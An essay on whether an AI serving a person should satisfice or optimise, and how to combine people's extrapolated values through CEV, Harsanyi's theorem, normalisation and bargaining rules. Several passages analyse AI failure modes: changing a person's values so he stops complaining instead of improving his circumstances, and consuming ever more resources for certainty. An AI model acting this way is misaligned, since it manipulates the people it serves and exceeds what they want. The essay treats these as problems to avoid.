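The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" in 1956 for the way people and animals choose when they can't examine every option. A year earlier he had described a man selling a house without knowing what offers will come. The man sets a price he would accept and sells when an offer reaches it. If none does, he can set a different price and keep waiting. Simon called this kind of standard an aspiration level, and suggested that it rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

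Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 100,000 and 200,000 dollars, and waiting for another one costs the seller 2,000. If he turns down *r* thousand dollars, the next offer will improve on it by an average of

(200 − *r*)²/200

thousand dollars, counting an offer that is no better as an improvement of zero. At *r* = 180 this is exactly 2, the cost of waiting, so he does best to accept the first offer of 180,000 or more. Somebody watching him couldn't tell whether he was optimising with an eye on the cost of search or simply thought 180,000 was enough. But Simon doubted that people usually know the odds well enough to do this calculation. A real seller has to pick a rough figure and adjust it.

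A powerful AI would have less need for rough figures. If each new offer cost the seller $20 instead of $2,000, then by the same formula the seller should hold out for $198,000. Likewise, the less effort an AI needs to compare futures for Fred, the closer to the best one it should get before it stops looking.

Yudkowsky worried that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. To avoid creating such people, an AI would have to use cruder models, which might predict any one individual less accurately. He thought this could be acceptable because the modelling doesn't have to be perfect, "only enough to satisfice".

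This kind of satisficing is compatible with aiming for the best. In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky compares the problem to writing a chess program. Telling the program to make "good moves" is no use until someone has defined winning in a form that a computer can check. Given that definition and unlimited computing power, the program could play perfect chess. A real program has limited computing power, so it only approximates perfect play. Fred's AI could miss his best future for the same reason, while still aiming for it.

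### Turning down something better

The philosopher Michael Slote defended a bolder idea in the 1980s. He imagines a man at work in the middle of the afternoon who has had a good lunch and isn't hungry. The man would enjoy one of the free snacks within reach, but he doesn't take one because he is fine as he is. Slote thinks this can be perfectly rational. The man knows the better option is there and declines it, so he isn't settling for less to cut a search short.

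Slote also applies the idea to helping others. In his example, a hotel manager finds a poor family stranded outside on a cold night and offers them a free cabin. She picks the first empty one that is large enough and in good repair, without going through the whole list to find the best. Slote sees nothing wrong with that.

The example is persuasive partly because going through the list takes time. Suppose instead that the manager has two keys in her hand. Both cabins are good enough, but one has a better view and softer beds, nobody else needs either, and both keys are equally easy to hand over. It is hard to see why she would knowingly give the family the worse cabin. The main objection to satisficing in Slote's sense is that a rule permitting anything above a threshold also permits the worse of two options when the better one requires no more sacrifice.

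Adding that the manager should choose the better of two options that take equal trouble would still leave her to decide how much better a cabin must be to justify a little extra trouble. Once she weighs benefits against trouble in every case, she is optimising again. The philosopher Chris Tucker, who imagined the genie offering any degree of well-being, distinguishes satisficing from giving up a better option for a countervailing reason, such as saving trouble or keeping a promise. A satisficer, on his account, has no such reason and chooses the good enough option because it already gives her what she really wants. Tucker defends satisficing in this sense, but he thinks that many supposed defences of it only defend choosing less for a countervailing reason.

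The man with the snacks may have such a reason too. Perhaps he values moderation and would rather be someone who doesn't take every pleasure on offer. Then an afternoon without the snack is better by his own standards, if he judges the whole afternoon and not just the taste. Fred ranks complete futures, so if he values moderation, his ranking already includes it.

Satisficing is harder to defend when an AI does it for Fred than when Fred does it for himself. A diner who skips dessert may be admirably moderate, but a waiter who brings him the second-best dessert because it is good enough shows no moderation on his behalf. If Fred's extrapolated values put one future above another, taking into account everything he cares about, and the AI could bring about either with equal ease, it needs some reason to give him the worse one besides its being good enough.

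### When no option is best

Satisficing can seem unavoidable when there is always a better option. If Tucker's genie offers Fred as many good years as he likes, Fred can't optimise, so he has to settle for some number.

The objection that it is irrational to choose the worse of two equally easy options is weaker here, because it applies to every choice Fred could make. Asking for a million years is no harder than asking for a thousand, and asking for a billion is no harder than asking for a million. If such a choice were always irrational, Fred couldn't act rationally at all. Some choices are still more sensible than others, and he would find it hard to justify asking for only thirty years.

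A threshold has a clear meaning if his utility has an upper bound, as with the bounded formula for the EverBetter Wine, because it then marks how close he is to the most he could ever get. If his utility is simply the number of years, his ranking gives him no point at which to stop, so he has to stop for some other reason, such as the genie running out of patience.

But even though Fred has to settle, he may wish he could have named more, so this case gives little support to the man who is content to leave the snacks alone. The case also may never arise for a real AI, if the reachable universe has only finitely many distinguishable states. Gaps in Fred's ranking don't force the AI to satisfice either, because it can pick a maximal future without turning down anything he ranks higher.

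### Why maximising a bounded utility is different

A person whose utility has a maximum can get enough without being a satisficer. If Fred satiates at four hours of music and four with friends, he has no use for a ninth hour because, by his values, it improves nothing. A satisficer may turn down a free ninth hour even though he agrees it would make his week better. He can also stop below his maximum, if he has one, whereas Fred needs to reach his.

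One can write a threshold as a utility function that assigns 1 to every future that is good enough and 0 to all the rest. An AI that maximised this function would have no preference among the good enough futures, even where Fred does. If the AI can't be certain of succeeding, it will keep trying to raise the probability of a good enough future, which is very unlike how someone who is easily satisfied behaves.

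Suppose Fred's future counts as a success if he gets two things, good health and peace with his brother. It has a utility of 1 if he gets both and 0 otherwise. If the AI spends *x* units of resources on either goal, it achieves that goal with probability 1 − 2^(−*x*), so each extra unit halves the chance of failure. The two goals are independent. If it spends *a* units on one and *b* on the other, the probability of success is

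(1 − 2^(−*a*)) × (1 − 2^(−*b*)) = 1 − 2^(−*a*) − 2^(−*b*) + 2^(−(*a* + *b*)).

Splitting 12 units six and six succeeds with probability 0.969, compared with 0.961 for five and seven and 0.934 for four and eight. The even split is always the single best one because, for a fixed total, the last term in the formula is the same however the AI divides the units, and the sum of the two subtracted terms is smallest when *a* and *b* are equal.

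If four units had been certain to achieve each goal, every split that gave each goal at least four would have tied for best, as with Fred's free hours. Here his utility has only two levels, and he can't want anything beyond the upper one, but one division is still best because success is uncertain. Each extra unit also helps a little. With 20 units the AI can raise the probability of success to 0.998, and with 24 to about 0.9995. A bound on Fred's utility therefore doesn't give the AI a reason to leave anything unused.

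Nick Bostrom makes a similar point in *Superintelligence* about an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to check.

A satisficing AI that only needed a 90 per cent chance of success could stop at about 8.6 units, evenly divided. With 12 units, it could choose any split that gave each goal at least about 3.4. But its rule also allows a plan that uses every star within reach and succeeds with probability 0.9999, so someone who wanted the AI to act with restraint would need to specify that separately.

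One way to do that is to count the value of the resources for other uses. Suppose each unit the AI leaves unspent adds 0.01 to Fred's utility. The AI then does best to spend about 12.2 units and leave him the rest. If a leftover unit adds only 0.001, it should spend about 18.9. In both cases the AI stops without any threshold, because the certainty gained by spending more would add less to Fred's utility than leaving him the resources.

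### What Yudkowsky wanted the AI to settle for

Yudkowsky most clearly accepts several good answers when discussing definitions of volition. If there were several "satisficing endpoints", each optimal by its own criterion, his response was "okay. Whatever", provided that people ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". He was prepared to accept an arbitrary choice among definitions if none stood out as best and the result was good. An endpoint can be both satisficing and optimal in this sense because each is best by its own definition and no common criterion ranks them all, so choosing one doesn't mean settling for a worse option.

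For Fred, this would mean not worrying much about whether extrapolation makes him a hunter or a mathematician, as long as each would have a splendid life by his own standards. Fred may find that too lax, since he can live only one of these lives, and the hunter wouldn't regard the mathematician's life as an equally good way of getting what he wants.

In a later, more careful remark quoted on LessWrong's page on CEV, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" means an AI run on an extrapolated human should act only on the parts of that person's extrapolated wishes that agree, not that all of them have to agree. Where extrapolation could lead to several outcomes, the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". His example is a single human, so it applies to someone like Fred. If Fred might become either man, the AI shouldn't pick one for him and build that man's world, even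 if both worlds would be good to live in.

The two statements are compatible if they concern different choices. Whoever builds the AI has to give it an initial definition of volition, and so can't avoid influencing the result. Once the AI is running, it can often avoid making Fred's choices for him. In Yudkowsky's plan, the first procedure only has to be good enough to find a better one.

The commenter's claim that CEV aims for the optimal future, which Arbital supports, can also be true, because the best thing for an AI to do might be to leave a great deal undecided. Suppose Fred would rather marry someone he chose than someone the AI chose for him, even if the AI would choose slightly better. Then a future in which the AI arranges his marriage isn't his best future.

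Yudkowsky describes something like this in his account of a Nice Place to Live. He suggests that the AI should choose a small set of background rules and not "optimize every detail of individual lives". These rules are features of the world that behave like laws of nature, and people should be able to learn them all in a reasonable time and predict how they work. One current rule, which he would like to change, is that people grow old, lose neurons and die. An AI could change that rule for Fred and still let him decide whom to marry and whether to learn the violin. Yudkowsky didn't want to build these features into the first procedure. They were his guesses about what people would want, and he thought the extrapolation should be able to work them out.

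The reconciliation is only partial, however, because Fred might not care much who decides. If his extrapolated self would happily let the AI choose his house, career and wife, and the AI knew which choices he ranked highest, it would have no reason to offer him merely satisfactory ones. Leaving things open makes sense when Fred wants to choose, when the AI doesn't know what he wants, or when his values don't settle the matter. An optimiser could accept all of these reasons, since none requires the AI to withhold a future that Fred would prefer, all things considered.

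Yudkowsky thought an AI needs less agreement to steer people away from a narrow slice of possible futures than to steer them into one. He was writing about agreement between people, but much the same holds for agreement between the selves that Fred might become. If Fred's best future is unique, it is the narrowest slice there could be. An AI would have to know almost everything about him to choose that future, whereas it needs to know very little about him to keep the solar system from being turned into paperclips.

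### Content afterwards or willing beforehand

An AI meant to keep satisfactory futures open for Fred needs to know which futures are satisfactory. The LessWrong dispute about the dogs suggests two standards. One is that Fred would not complain about the future afterwards, and the other is that he would willingly choose it beforehand. These standards give very different results when an AI can change the person.

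In a comment under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky describes a version of himself who is addicted to heroin and thinks it is an excellent idea. He doesn't want anyone to treat this as a reason to give him heroin now. He suggests that extrapolation should use his current values to judge possible future experiences, including the new desires he might acquire. On this approach, Fred can look forward to learning to love opera if he wants to become a person who loves it, but his later pleasure wouldn't be enough to justify the change.

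A milder example, from Arbital's list of unhelpful ways to choose someone's pizza, is giving a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best to them. A vegetarian who didn't know what was on the pizza might enjoy it and never complain, even though she would not have chosen it.

If the only test were whether Fred is content afterwards, an AI could pass it by changing Fred instead of his circumstances. Making him stop missing his brother might be easier than reconciling the two of them. A satisficing AI could take this route, and an AI that tried to maximise his contentment might favour it. Yudkowsky illustrates a similar failure with the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from harm and distress but disregard their liberty.

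When Fred opens box A and finds it empty, his disappointment is good evidence that something went wrong. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on such evidence in advance: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Predictable regret can therefore count against a future, at least if nobody caused it by tampering with Fred, but the absence of regret is much weaker evidence for that future.

The alternative is to ask whether Fred would willingly choose the future beforehand. Asking Fred as he is today would rule out too much. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people in 1800. Abolitionists would be glad to see slavery gone, but he thinks most of them would recoil from marriage between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us in the same way. So the future has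 to be one Fred would choose with better knowledge and more thought, but on behalf of the man he is now.

Whether Fred would willingly choose a future also depends on the alternatives. He might gladly choose a life by the sea over his present life, but he would not choose to live there alone if he could have his friends nearby as well. If the only alternative is the present, every future that is an improvement meets the "would willingly choose" condition, but if the alternatives include everything the AI could do, only a best future meets it.

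A future can pass the easier version of this test, leave Fred content for the rest of his life and still be far from his best. How much he loses by settling for a "good enough" future depends on his values. If his concern for others never levels off, he could get everything he wants for himself and still miss nearly all of the utility available. He would have chosen that life over his present one, and he might be happy in it unless he thought about the people he could have helped. If he cares only about himself and his wants can be fully met, the same life could be the best there is.

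A low threshold can still be useful as a safety check. Arbital describes a plan that extrapolates the wishes of the people who contributed to an AI project and uses them to give a single yes or no to the future the AI proposes. Arbital calls this a judgment about "satisficing in some sense", because it concerns only whether the proposal is too horrible to allow. The procedure removes any thought that a rejection might lead to something better. Fred's AI could put the same question to his extrapolated self before acting. If he could reject a wonderful future in the hope of a slightly better one, the check might never let anything through. But few people would want the AI to aim only for a future that isn't horrible.

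A low threshold also gives power to whoever chooses among the futures that pass it. Yudkowsky raised this problem for programmers who might have to try more than one way of extrapolating humankind. He would call it gerrymandering if they searched the satisfactory solutions for one that suited them especially well. He was willing to allow them about three tries, which he calculated as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. By the same measure, a free choice among sixteen good enough futures for Fred amounts to four bits. An AI company with that choice could pick the future in which Fred is happiest to keep paying for its services. Fred would have little to complain about, but the company would have used his low threshold for its own benefit.

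### Leaving the choice to Fred

Letting Fred choose would avoid that. One of Arbital's suggestions is that the AI let the person with circular tastes in pizza pick his own toppings, while it concentrates on making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. This works because the AI knows he doesn't want to be poisoned, but his preferences don't settle whether he should have onions or mushrooms.

An AI can let Fred choose without obeying everything he says. Yudkowsky considers a genie that explains to Fred why his wish is dangerous, then grants it when he tells it to stop arguing. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting him. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should back off when Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's volitions and too fond of interfering. An AI might be much better at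 extrapolating Fred's volition, so it could have more reason to step in, but it would also be much harder to resist if it was wrong.

The case for waiting is strongest when Fred's values are still open. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he will settle on hunting and a 40 per cent chance that he will settle on mathematics. A world full of game would be worth 1 to the hunter and 0.3 to the mathematician. If the AI builds it now, the expected value is

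0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

If it waits until Fred has decided and then builds the right world, he gets 1, less whatever the delay has cost him. At a cost of 1 per cent of the remaining value per year, a wait of up to 32 years is worthwhile. If the AI were 95 per cent sure of hunting, building at once would be worth 0.965, and it should wait no more than three years. (The calculation treats the best world for each man as equally valuable, which is itself a choice that Fred's preferences may not settle.)

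The result depends heavily on how much is lost by waiting. For a man of seventy in poor health, a year is a large part of what he has left, so he has less reason to keep his options open. If the AI first cures his illnesses and stops him ageing, the loss from waiting might fall to a hundredth of a per cent a year. On the 60 per cent estimate, he could then take more than three thousand years to decide. This is one attraction of Yudkowsky's emergency first aid. Almost any version of Fred would want to be alive and healthy, so the AI can act on that immediately, and he then loses much less by waiting on everything else. Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up", and he advised going slowly afterwards.

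If Fred delayed for a few thousand years, he would lose only a minute fraction of the matter in the reachable universe as it shrinks. Delay is more serious if other people are suffering and Fred would want to help them, because they would go on suffering while he thinks. An AI could help them in the meantime if all the men Fred might become would agree to it.

Some choices won't stay open whatever the AI does. If Fred takes thirty years to decide whether to marry Anna, she may marry someone else, and an AI that respected her wishes couldn't prevent it. Some commitments, such as a promise or a decision to raise a child, are valuable partly because they close off alternatives. An AI that tried to maximise the number of options Fred had left would get in the way of such commitments, including marriage. It should keep options open so that he can choose among them, and let him close them when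 he wants to.

Fred also has to be in a fit state to choose. In discussing children, Yudkowsky speculated that humanity might define a range of "satisficing" minds and require others to grow into it before deciding what to become. A six-year-old, for instance, might first have to reach the equivalent of eighteen. He also expected that as people became wiser, their decisions would differ less from their volitions, until they could vote for what they wanted. Similarly, the AI might stop Fred from choosing the empty box early on, but his own decision could settle the matter once he knew roughly what the AI knows about the boxes.

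He may never get that far if the AI is too helpful. Yudkowsky thought a CEV that argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, would probably harm them, because they should work out their own philosophies. If they always asked their extrapolated selves for the answer, they might one day be told, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." Similarly, if Fred kept asking the AI what he would decide if he thought about it, he could end up with no way of deciding for the AI to predict. But if the AI said nothing, he would have to guess about the boxes. It would have to tell him enough about hunting and mathematics for him to make an informed choice, and he might come to love whichever it described first.

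## Combining the extrapolated values of several people

Suppose Fred shares his AI with Anna, and extrapolation has given each of them one complete ranking of futures. The AI has 12 units of resources to divide between them. Fred wants 4 units and Anna wants 5, and neither has any use for more.

### When there is enough for everyone

Any split that gives Fred at least 4 units and Anna at least 5 gives both their highest possible utility. Three units are left over, so there are many such splits, and the AI can choose any of them. To find one, it only needs to know how many units each person needs to reach that maximum, not whether a unit matters more to Fred than to Anna.

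If Fred wants 7 units and Anna wants 8, the AI is three units short. It shouldn't give either of them more than they want, but it could still choose any split from 4 for Fred and 8 for Anna to 7 for Fred and 5 for Anna. Moving from one of these splits to another always helps one person and hurts the other, and neither person's ranking determines how to weigh the gain against the loss.

Suppose Fred and Anna again want 4 and 5 units, and Carl, who always wants more, joins them. Fred and Anna don't care what happens to the three spare units, but Carl does, so the AI should give them to him. If it keeps Fred and Anna fully satisfied, the only best division is now 4, 5 and 3, whereas without Carl several divisions were equally good. But a fourth unit for Carl would have to come from Fred or Anna, and the AI would then have to weigh his gain against their loss.

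With a billion units, Carl could have all but nine of them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, describes a similar arrangement for whole civilisations. In its example, most people want something like the common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get close to the best future they could imagine. The arrangement depends on one side being easy to satisfy. If Anna were as insatiable as Carl, each could always use whatever the other received.

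### What abundance cannot settle

People also have wishes about how others live. A reader commenting on Arbital's account of CEV accepted that enormous growth would ease conflicts between people who just want happy, normal lives. But the reader pointed out that many people have preferences about the wider world, and that these compete because satisfying any of them takes resources.

Some wishes would conflict even if resources were unlimited. Fred might become a vegetarian who wants nobody anywhere to kill an animal, while Anna wants to hunt. Giving Anna her own galaxy wouldn't help, because Fred's wish covers that galaxy too. They may still be able to compromise if they care about different parts of the hunt. If he objects to the suffering and she enjoys the chase, mechanical deer that feel nothing might satisfy them both. But if she wants the deer to be real, nothing the AI can build will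 satisfy both of them.

An AI that served only Fred could easily satisfy his wish to be the richest person. But if Anna has the same wish, a split of 7 and 5 satisfies one and disappoints the other, and so does a split of 7 billion and 5 billion. In a group of a thousand people who all want to be the richest, at most one can succeed. No amount of resources can satiate them all, even though each has a bounded utility that the AI could satiate if it served nobody else.

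Such wishes can also use up resources that nobody would otherwise want. Forethought mentions people who might want more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. The rivals may not care about art for its own sake, but each has a reason to claim another galaxy whenever the other does. Extrapolation might weaken this wish in people who would like to be less envious, but perhaps not in people who are proud of being competitive.

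### Harsanyi's theorem

When the AI can't give everyone their best future, an obvious method is to add up everyone's utility and choose the future with the highest total. By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists had abandoned this method because they doubted that anyone could measure and compare utilities as it requires. John Harsanyi defended it in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

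Hilary Greaves sets out the three conditions of Harsanyi's theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The first two are that each person's ranking of gambles and the overall ranking, which the AI would act on, obey the axioms of expected utility theory. The third is that if everybody finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if at least one person prefers it. Harsanyi proved that the overall ranking must then match a sum of the individual utilities, given a suitable scale for each person.

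A rule that doesn't add people's utilities can break these conditions. Suppose that future P has a utility of 1 for Fred and 0 for Anna, Q has 0 for Fred and 1 for Anna, and R has 0.4 for each. An AI that judges every future by the utility of whoever is worse off in it gives P and Q a value of 0 and R a value of 0.4. If it follows expected utility, it values a coin toss between P and Q at 0 and chooses R. But the toss gives Fred and Anna an expected utility of 0.5 each, so both prefer the toss. An AI that adds their utilities would also choose the toss, because it values the toss at 1 and R at 0.8.

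The general proof uses the fact that mixing two gambles mixes their expected utilities in the same proportions, both for each person and overall. So if the overall utility depends only on the individual utilities, it must be a linear function of them, which means a weighted sum.

One can reject the theorem's conclusion by rejecting one of its conditions. By the sum, P is as good as the coin toss, but many people think the toss is better because it is fairer to give Anna a chance. Someone who values equality for its own sake may even prefer R to the toss, because R is the only one of the three futures in which nobody ends up behind. Greaves also mentions the objection that people's factual beliefs don't always deserve deference. For example, Fred and Anna might both want to fight a duel because each is sure of winning. This objection is weaker against CEV than against ordinary politics, since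 the extrapolated Fred and Anna would know their chances.

The proviso about scales is a bigger problem for the AI. Since the unit of Fred's utility is arbitrary, his numbers could be three times as large. P would then score 3 and Q would score 1, so the AI should choose P instead of being indifferent. Adding a constant to all of Fred's utilities wouldn't affect the choice, since it would change every future's total by the same amount. But the unit determines how much weight his preferences get, and Harsanyi's conditions don't determine the unit.

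Harsanyi also argued that a rational observer with an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in society would rank societies by adding up utilities. John Rawls thought the observer would choose the society in which the worst-off people do best. In either case, the observer has to decide whether he would rather be Fred in P or Anna in Q, and two observers who understand both lives perfectly may give different answers.

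### Putting everyone on the same scale

One simple way to fix the units is range normalisation, which gives each person's worst future a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. Economists call the rule that adds these scores relative utilitarianism. Take two people, A and B, and three futures:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's utility | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B's utility | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Raw sum | 10 | 56 | 100 |
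| A, normalised | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, normalised | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Normalised sum | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

Z has the highest raw sum only because B's utilities happen to be expressed in larger numbers. After normalisation, Y has the highest sum, and it is a fairly good future for both people.

*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that normalising stops people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. An AI that could read people's preferences from their brains wouldn't have to trust their reports, but it would still have to choose a unit of utility for each person. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives relative utilitarianism from axioms, as several earlier works did. At least one of its axioms relates the overall rankings for different sets of individual preferences, whereas Harsanyi's theorem deals with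 one set at a time. Such axioms can help fix the units that his theorem leaves open.

The result also depends on which futures are on the list. Adding a future W, with a utility of 100 for A and 0 for B, makes A's range ten times as wide, so X, Y, Z and W score 0.1, 0.06, 0 and 1 for A. The totals are 0.1, 0.56, 1 and 1, and Z and W tie for first. Y has fallen far behind, although neither person has changed their mind about it. This seems reasonable, because a coin toss between Z and W gives each of them an expected utility of 50 on their original scales. A prefers that to the utility of 6 from Y, and B is indifferent.

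Fred had no reason to mind which future the AI picked when two tied for best by his values. Here, A and B both mind a great deal, because one of them gets everything and the other nothing.

The result is harder to defend when the AI adds a future that nobody would choose. Take the original three futures and add V, which A rates at −90 and B at 0. V is far worse than X for A and no better for B. But A's range now runs from −90 to 10, so X, Y and Z score 1, 0.96 and 0.9 for A. With B's scores added, the totals are 1, 1.46 and 1.9, so Z wins. A loses most of their influence over the choice between Y and Z merely because a terrible future for them is possible. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes this weakness and proposes a measure that sets the scales using only futures that cannot be improved for one person without making another worse off. That measure would exclude V but keep W.

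Normalising requires a largest feasible utility, because the AI divides by the distance between a person's worst and best futures. If Carl's utility is the number of units he receives, and the AI can give him any number, he has no best future and the AI can't normalise. But his utility function doesn't need an upper bound if the supply of units is limited. If the AI has 12 units, Carl's best future is the one where he receives all 12, and each unit is worth a twelfth. (A bound that he could approach but never reach would also work, since the AI could score the bound itself as 1.) If the AI then discovers that it has 12,000 units, each one is worth only a thousandth as much as before on Carl's normalised scale, while Fred's scale stays the same because he is satiated. Moorhouse and MacAskill objected to this effect when normalising is applied to rival moral views.

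### Bargaining for an equal share

In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different use for each person's feasible maximum. They start from what each person would get without an agreement, then work out the most each could gain without leaving anyone else worse off than with no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky bargain gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum gain and makes that fraction as large as possible.

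When Fred wants 7 units and Anna wants 8, each may value every unit equally until they have enough. Without an agreement, both get nothing. The bargain then gives Fred 5.6 units and Anna 6.4, which is 80 per cent of what each of them wants. Other rules divide the same 12 units differently:

| Rule | Fred | Anna | Share of what Fred wants | Share of what Anna wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest normalised sum | 7 | 5 | 100% | 62.5% |
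| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5.6 | 6.4 | 80% | 80% |
| Nash (highest product of gains) | 6 | 6 | about 86% | 75% |

The normalised sum satisfies Fred first because he needs slightly less to be satisfied. Measuring Fred's utility in different units would not change any of these results, so all three rules avoid the problem of scale, but each applies a different standard of fairness.

The bargain also depends on what each person would have without an agreement. If Fred would have 4 units without one and Anna would have none, he can gain at most 3 and she can gain at most 8. Each then gets eight elevenths of their maximum gain. Fred ends up with about 6.2 units and Anna with 5.8, because he would have had more without an agreement.

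An insatiable person affects the two rules differently. Suppose Fred could use 4 units, Anna 5, and Carl any amount. If there are 12 units to share, the normalised sum gives them 4, 5 and 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky bargain gives each of them about 57 per cent of their maximum, or 2.3, 2.9 and 6.9 units, so Fred and Anna get less than they could use because Carl wants so much. With 1,000 units, the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargain gives everybody just over 99 per cent of their maximum, and the choice between the rules hardly matters.

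### People with several sets of values

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each person has one complete ranking. If extrapolation could make Fred either a hunter or a mathematician, the AI has to decide how to count both versions before it can combine his wishes with Anna's. Giving each version a full vote would favor people who are hard to extrapolate, since a man who might become any of ten people would get ten votes. It seems fairer to divide one vote among his versions, but the AI would still have to choose how to divide it.

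Suppose the AI can create a world of game, a world of libraries, or a world with some of both. The hunter rates them 1, 0 and 0.6, the mathematician rates them 0, 1 and 0.6, and Anna rates them 1, 0 and 0.7. If the AI gives Fred's two versions equal weight, his averages are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. Adding Anna's scores gives 1.5, 0.5 and 1.3, so the world of game wins. Anna's ratings decide the outcome because Fred's two versions largely cancel each other out.

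But Fred's averages now cover only a tenth of the scale. If the AI normalises them again, they become 0, 0 and 1, and the totals are 1, 0 and 1.7. The mixed world wins, because Fred's slight preference for a compromise counts as much as Anna's strongest preference. Normalising again gives people with divided selves as much influence as everyone else, whereas the first method gives them less. Either method could be a reasonable way to give people an equal say.

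An AI could avoid choosing weights by acting only when every version of every person agrees. This would protect people from disasters they all want to avoid, but each additional person or version can only add disagreements.

Large groups may still be easier to extrapolate than individuals in one respect. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree with some proposal, while being much less sure about any one person. Insurers similarly predict how many houses will burn down but not which ones. However, this works only if the uncertainties about each person's verdict are largely independent. If everyone's verdict depends on which argument humanity hears first, the whole population may be as hard to predict as Fred.

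### Whether people agree more after extrapolation

The forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* suggests that the two parts of Yudkowsky's proposal conflict. Knowing that someone is a Marxist, a libertarian or a fundamentalist Christian tells you little about whether they are polite to their neighbours, more about how they vote, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they could. These ideals matter more the further the AI extrapolates, and a future that one person considers ideal may be terrible to another. The post therefore suggests finding what people agree on before extrapolating.

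Forethought gives a related reason to expect disagreement. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so people who want very different things can agree to pursue them. Once everyone has plenty of both, that agreement matters less. A future designed for the most intense pleasure may then look very different from one designed to satisfy people's preferences, even though people pursuing either one would have started by curing diseases.

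But finding agreement first also has a drawback. If Fred and Anna both wrongly believe that the diamond is in box A, they agree completely, and the AI will try to get them an empty box. If they disagree only because they have different mistaken beliefs about the boxes, extrapolation makes them agree. So the better order depends on how much of their disagreement is about facts. One commenter on the post replied that extrapolation should put people into concrete situations instead of consulting their slogans, which might also remove some ideological differences.

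### Coherence and influence

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed rules for deciding when people's extrapolated wishes agree enough for the AI to act. He called this agreement coherence. It increases as more people agree, and as they support a wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Spread in people's wishes also weakens it. He wanted it to be easier to block coherence than to create it.

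Yudkowsky said that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent, so the process isn't a majority vote. He gave no formula, but if the majority's preference had a strength of 0.1 and the minority's had a strength of 0.9, multiplying each strength by the percentage of people who hold the preference would give 6 for the majority and 9 for the minority.

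Yudkowsky used "influence" to mean what the AI does to serve the wishes on which people cohere. He wanted the AI to require more agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one, and he wanted muddle, spread and long distance to weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". With these rules, the AI would be good at avoiding disasters that almost nobody wants, but it would seldom choose between two good futures that divide people.

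Arbital compares CEV to Bostrom's parliament, in which members can spend their limited influence on the questions they care about most. A small group of vegans could therefore protect animals if most other people gained little from hurting them. But the same feature can help people with terrible wishes. Under the parliament's original fallback, a random member becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Thomas Cederborg objected to this fallback, and Yudkowsky agreed with the objection in a note added in 2023.

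Suppose 1 per cent of the members sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Even if all the other members would create that best future, the fallback is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to each of them. That is slightly worse than getting nothing. They would therefore do better to give the 1 per cent all the resources in exchange for being left alone. Yudkowsky accepted this as more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback.

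Long before that, two days after writing the 2004 proposal, he worried that his rules made it too hard for people to leave the programmers' first design behind. If every change requires a compromise, then so does abolishing that requirement. He now thought that a strong enough agreement might have to be able to rewrite the whole procedure. He came to treat the rules about coherence and influence like his other guesses about a Nice Place to Live, and would put them into the first procedure only if they didn't make it harder to replace.

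This gives a large majority more power over everyone else. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 per cent of people are nice even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. They might also exclude the 20 per cent from the procedure. He admitted that CEV as he understood it allowed this, but he thought that if the programmers adjusted the procedure until they liked the result, there would be little point in asking humanity.

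A later answer on Arbital applies if the contributors, once extrapolated, would reject the result as too horrible. The AI would then rerun the procedure, leaving out any part of an extrapolated person that would ignore everyone else's wishes if given unchecked power. The page argues that those parts cannot fairly complain, because they would have done the same to others. That seems a reasonable reply to a would-be tyrant, but Arbital's answer still relies on the contributors being nicer than the majority they are judging.

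### Starting from individuals or from humanity

Yudkowsky also considered an AI that gave each person their own wish, so that no majority could overrule anyone. He thought this might be a good arrangement for humanity to end up with, but a bad one to start with. The programmers would have to write rules for who counts as an individual, what belongs to whom, and how people may affect one another. If the AI could act only on individual wishes, no collective decision could change those rules, so the programmers would have to get them exactly right on the first try.

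His main argument was that a collective procedure can decide to become an individual one, but not the other way round. Humanity could consider the options and give every person an inviolable sphere, but a system of separate spheres couldn't abolish itself if even a few people refused to give theirs up. A similar dispute appears in the comments under *CEV*, where one commenter proposed a separate CEV for each community. Another objected that the AI would then be stuck with separate communities even if people later learned something that made them reject the idea.

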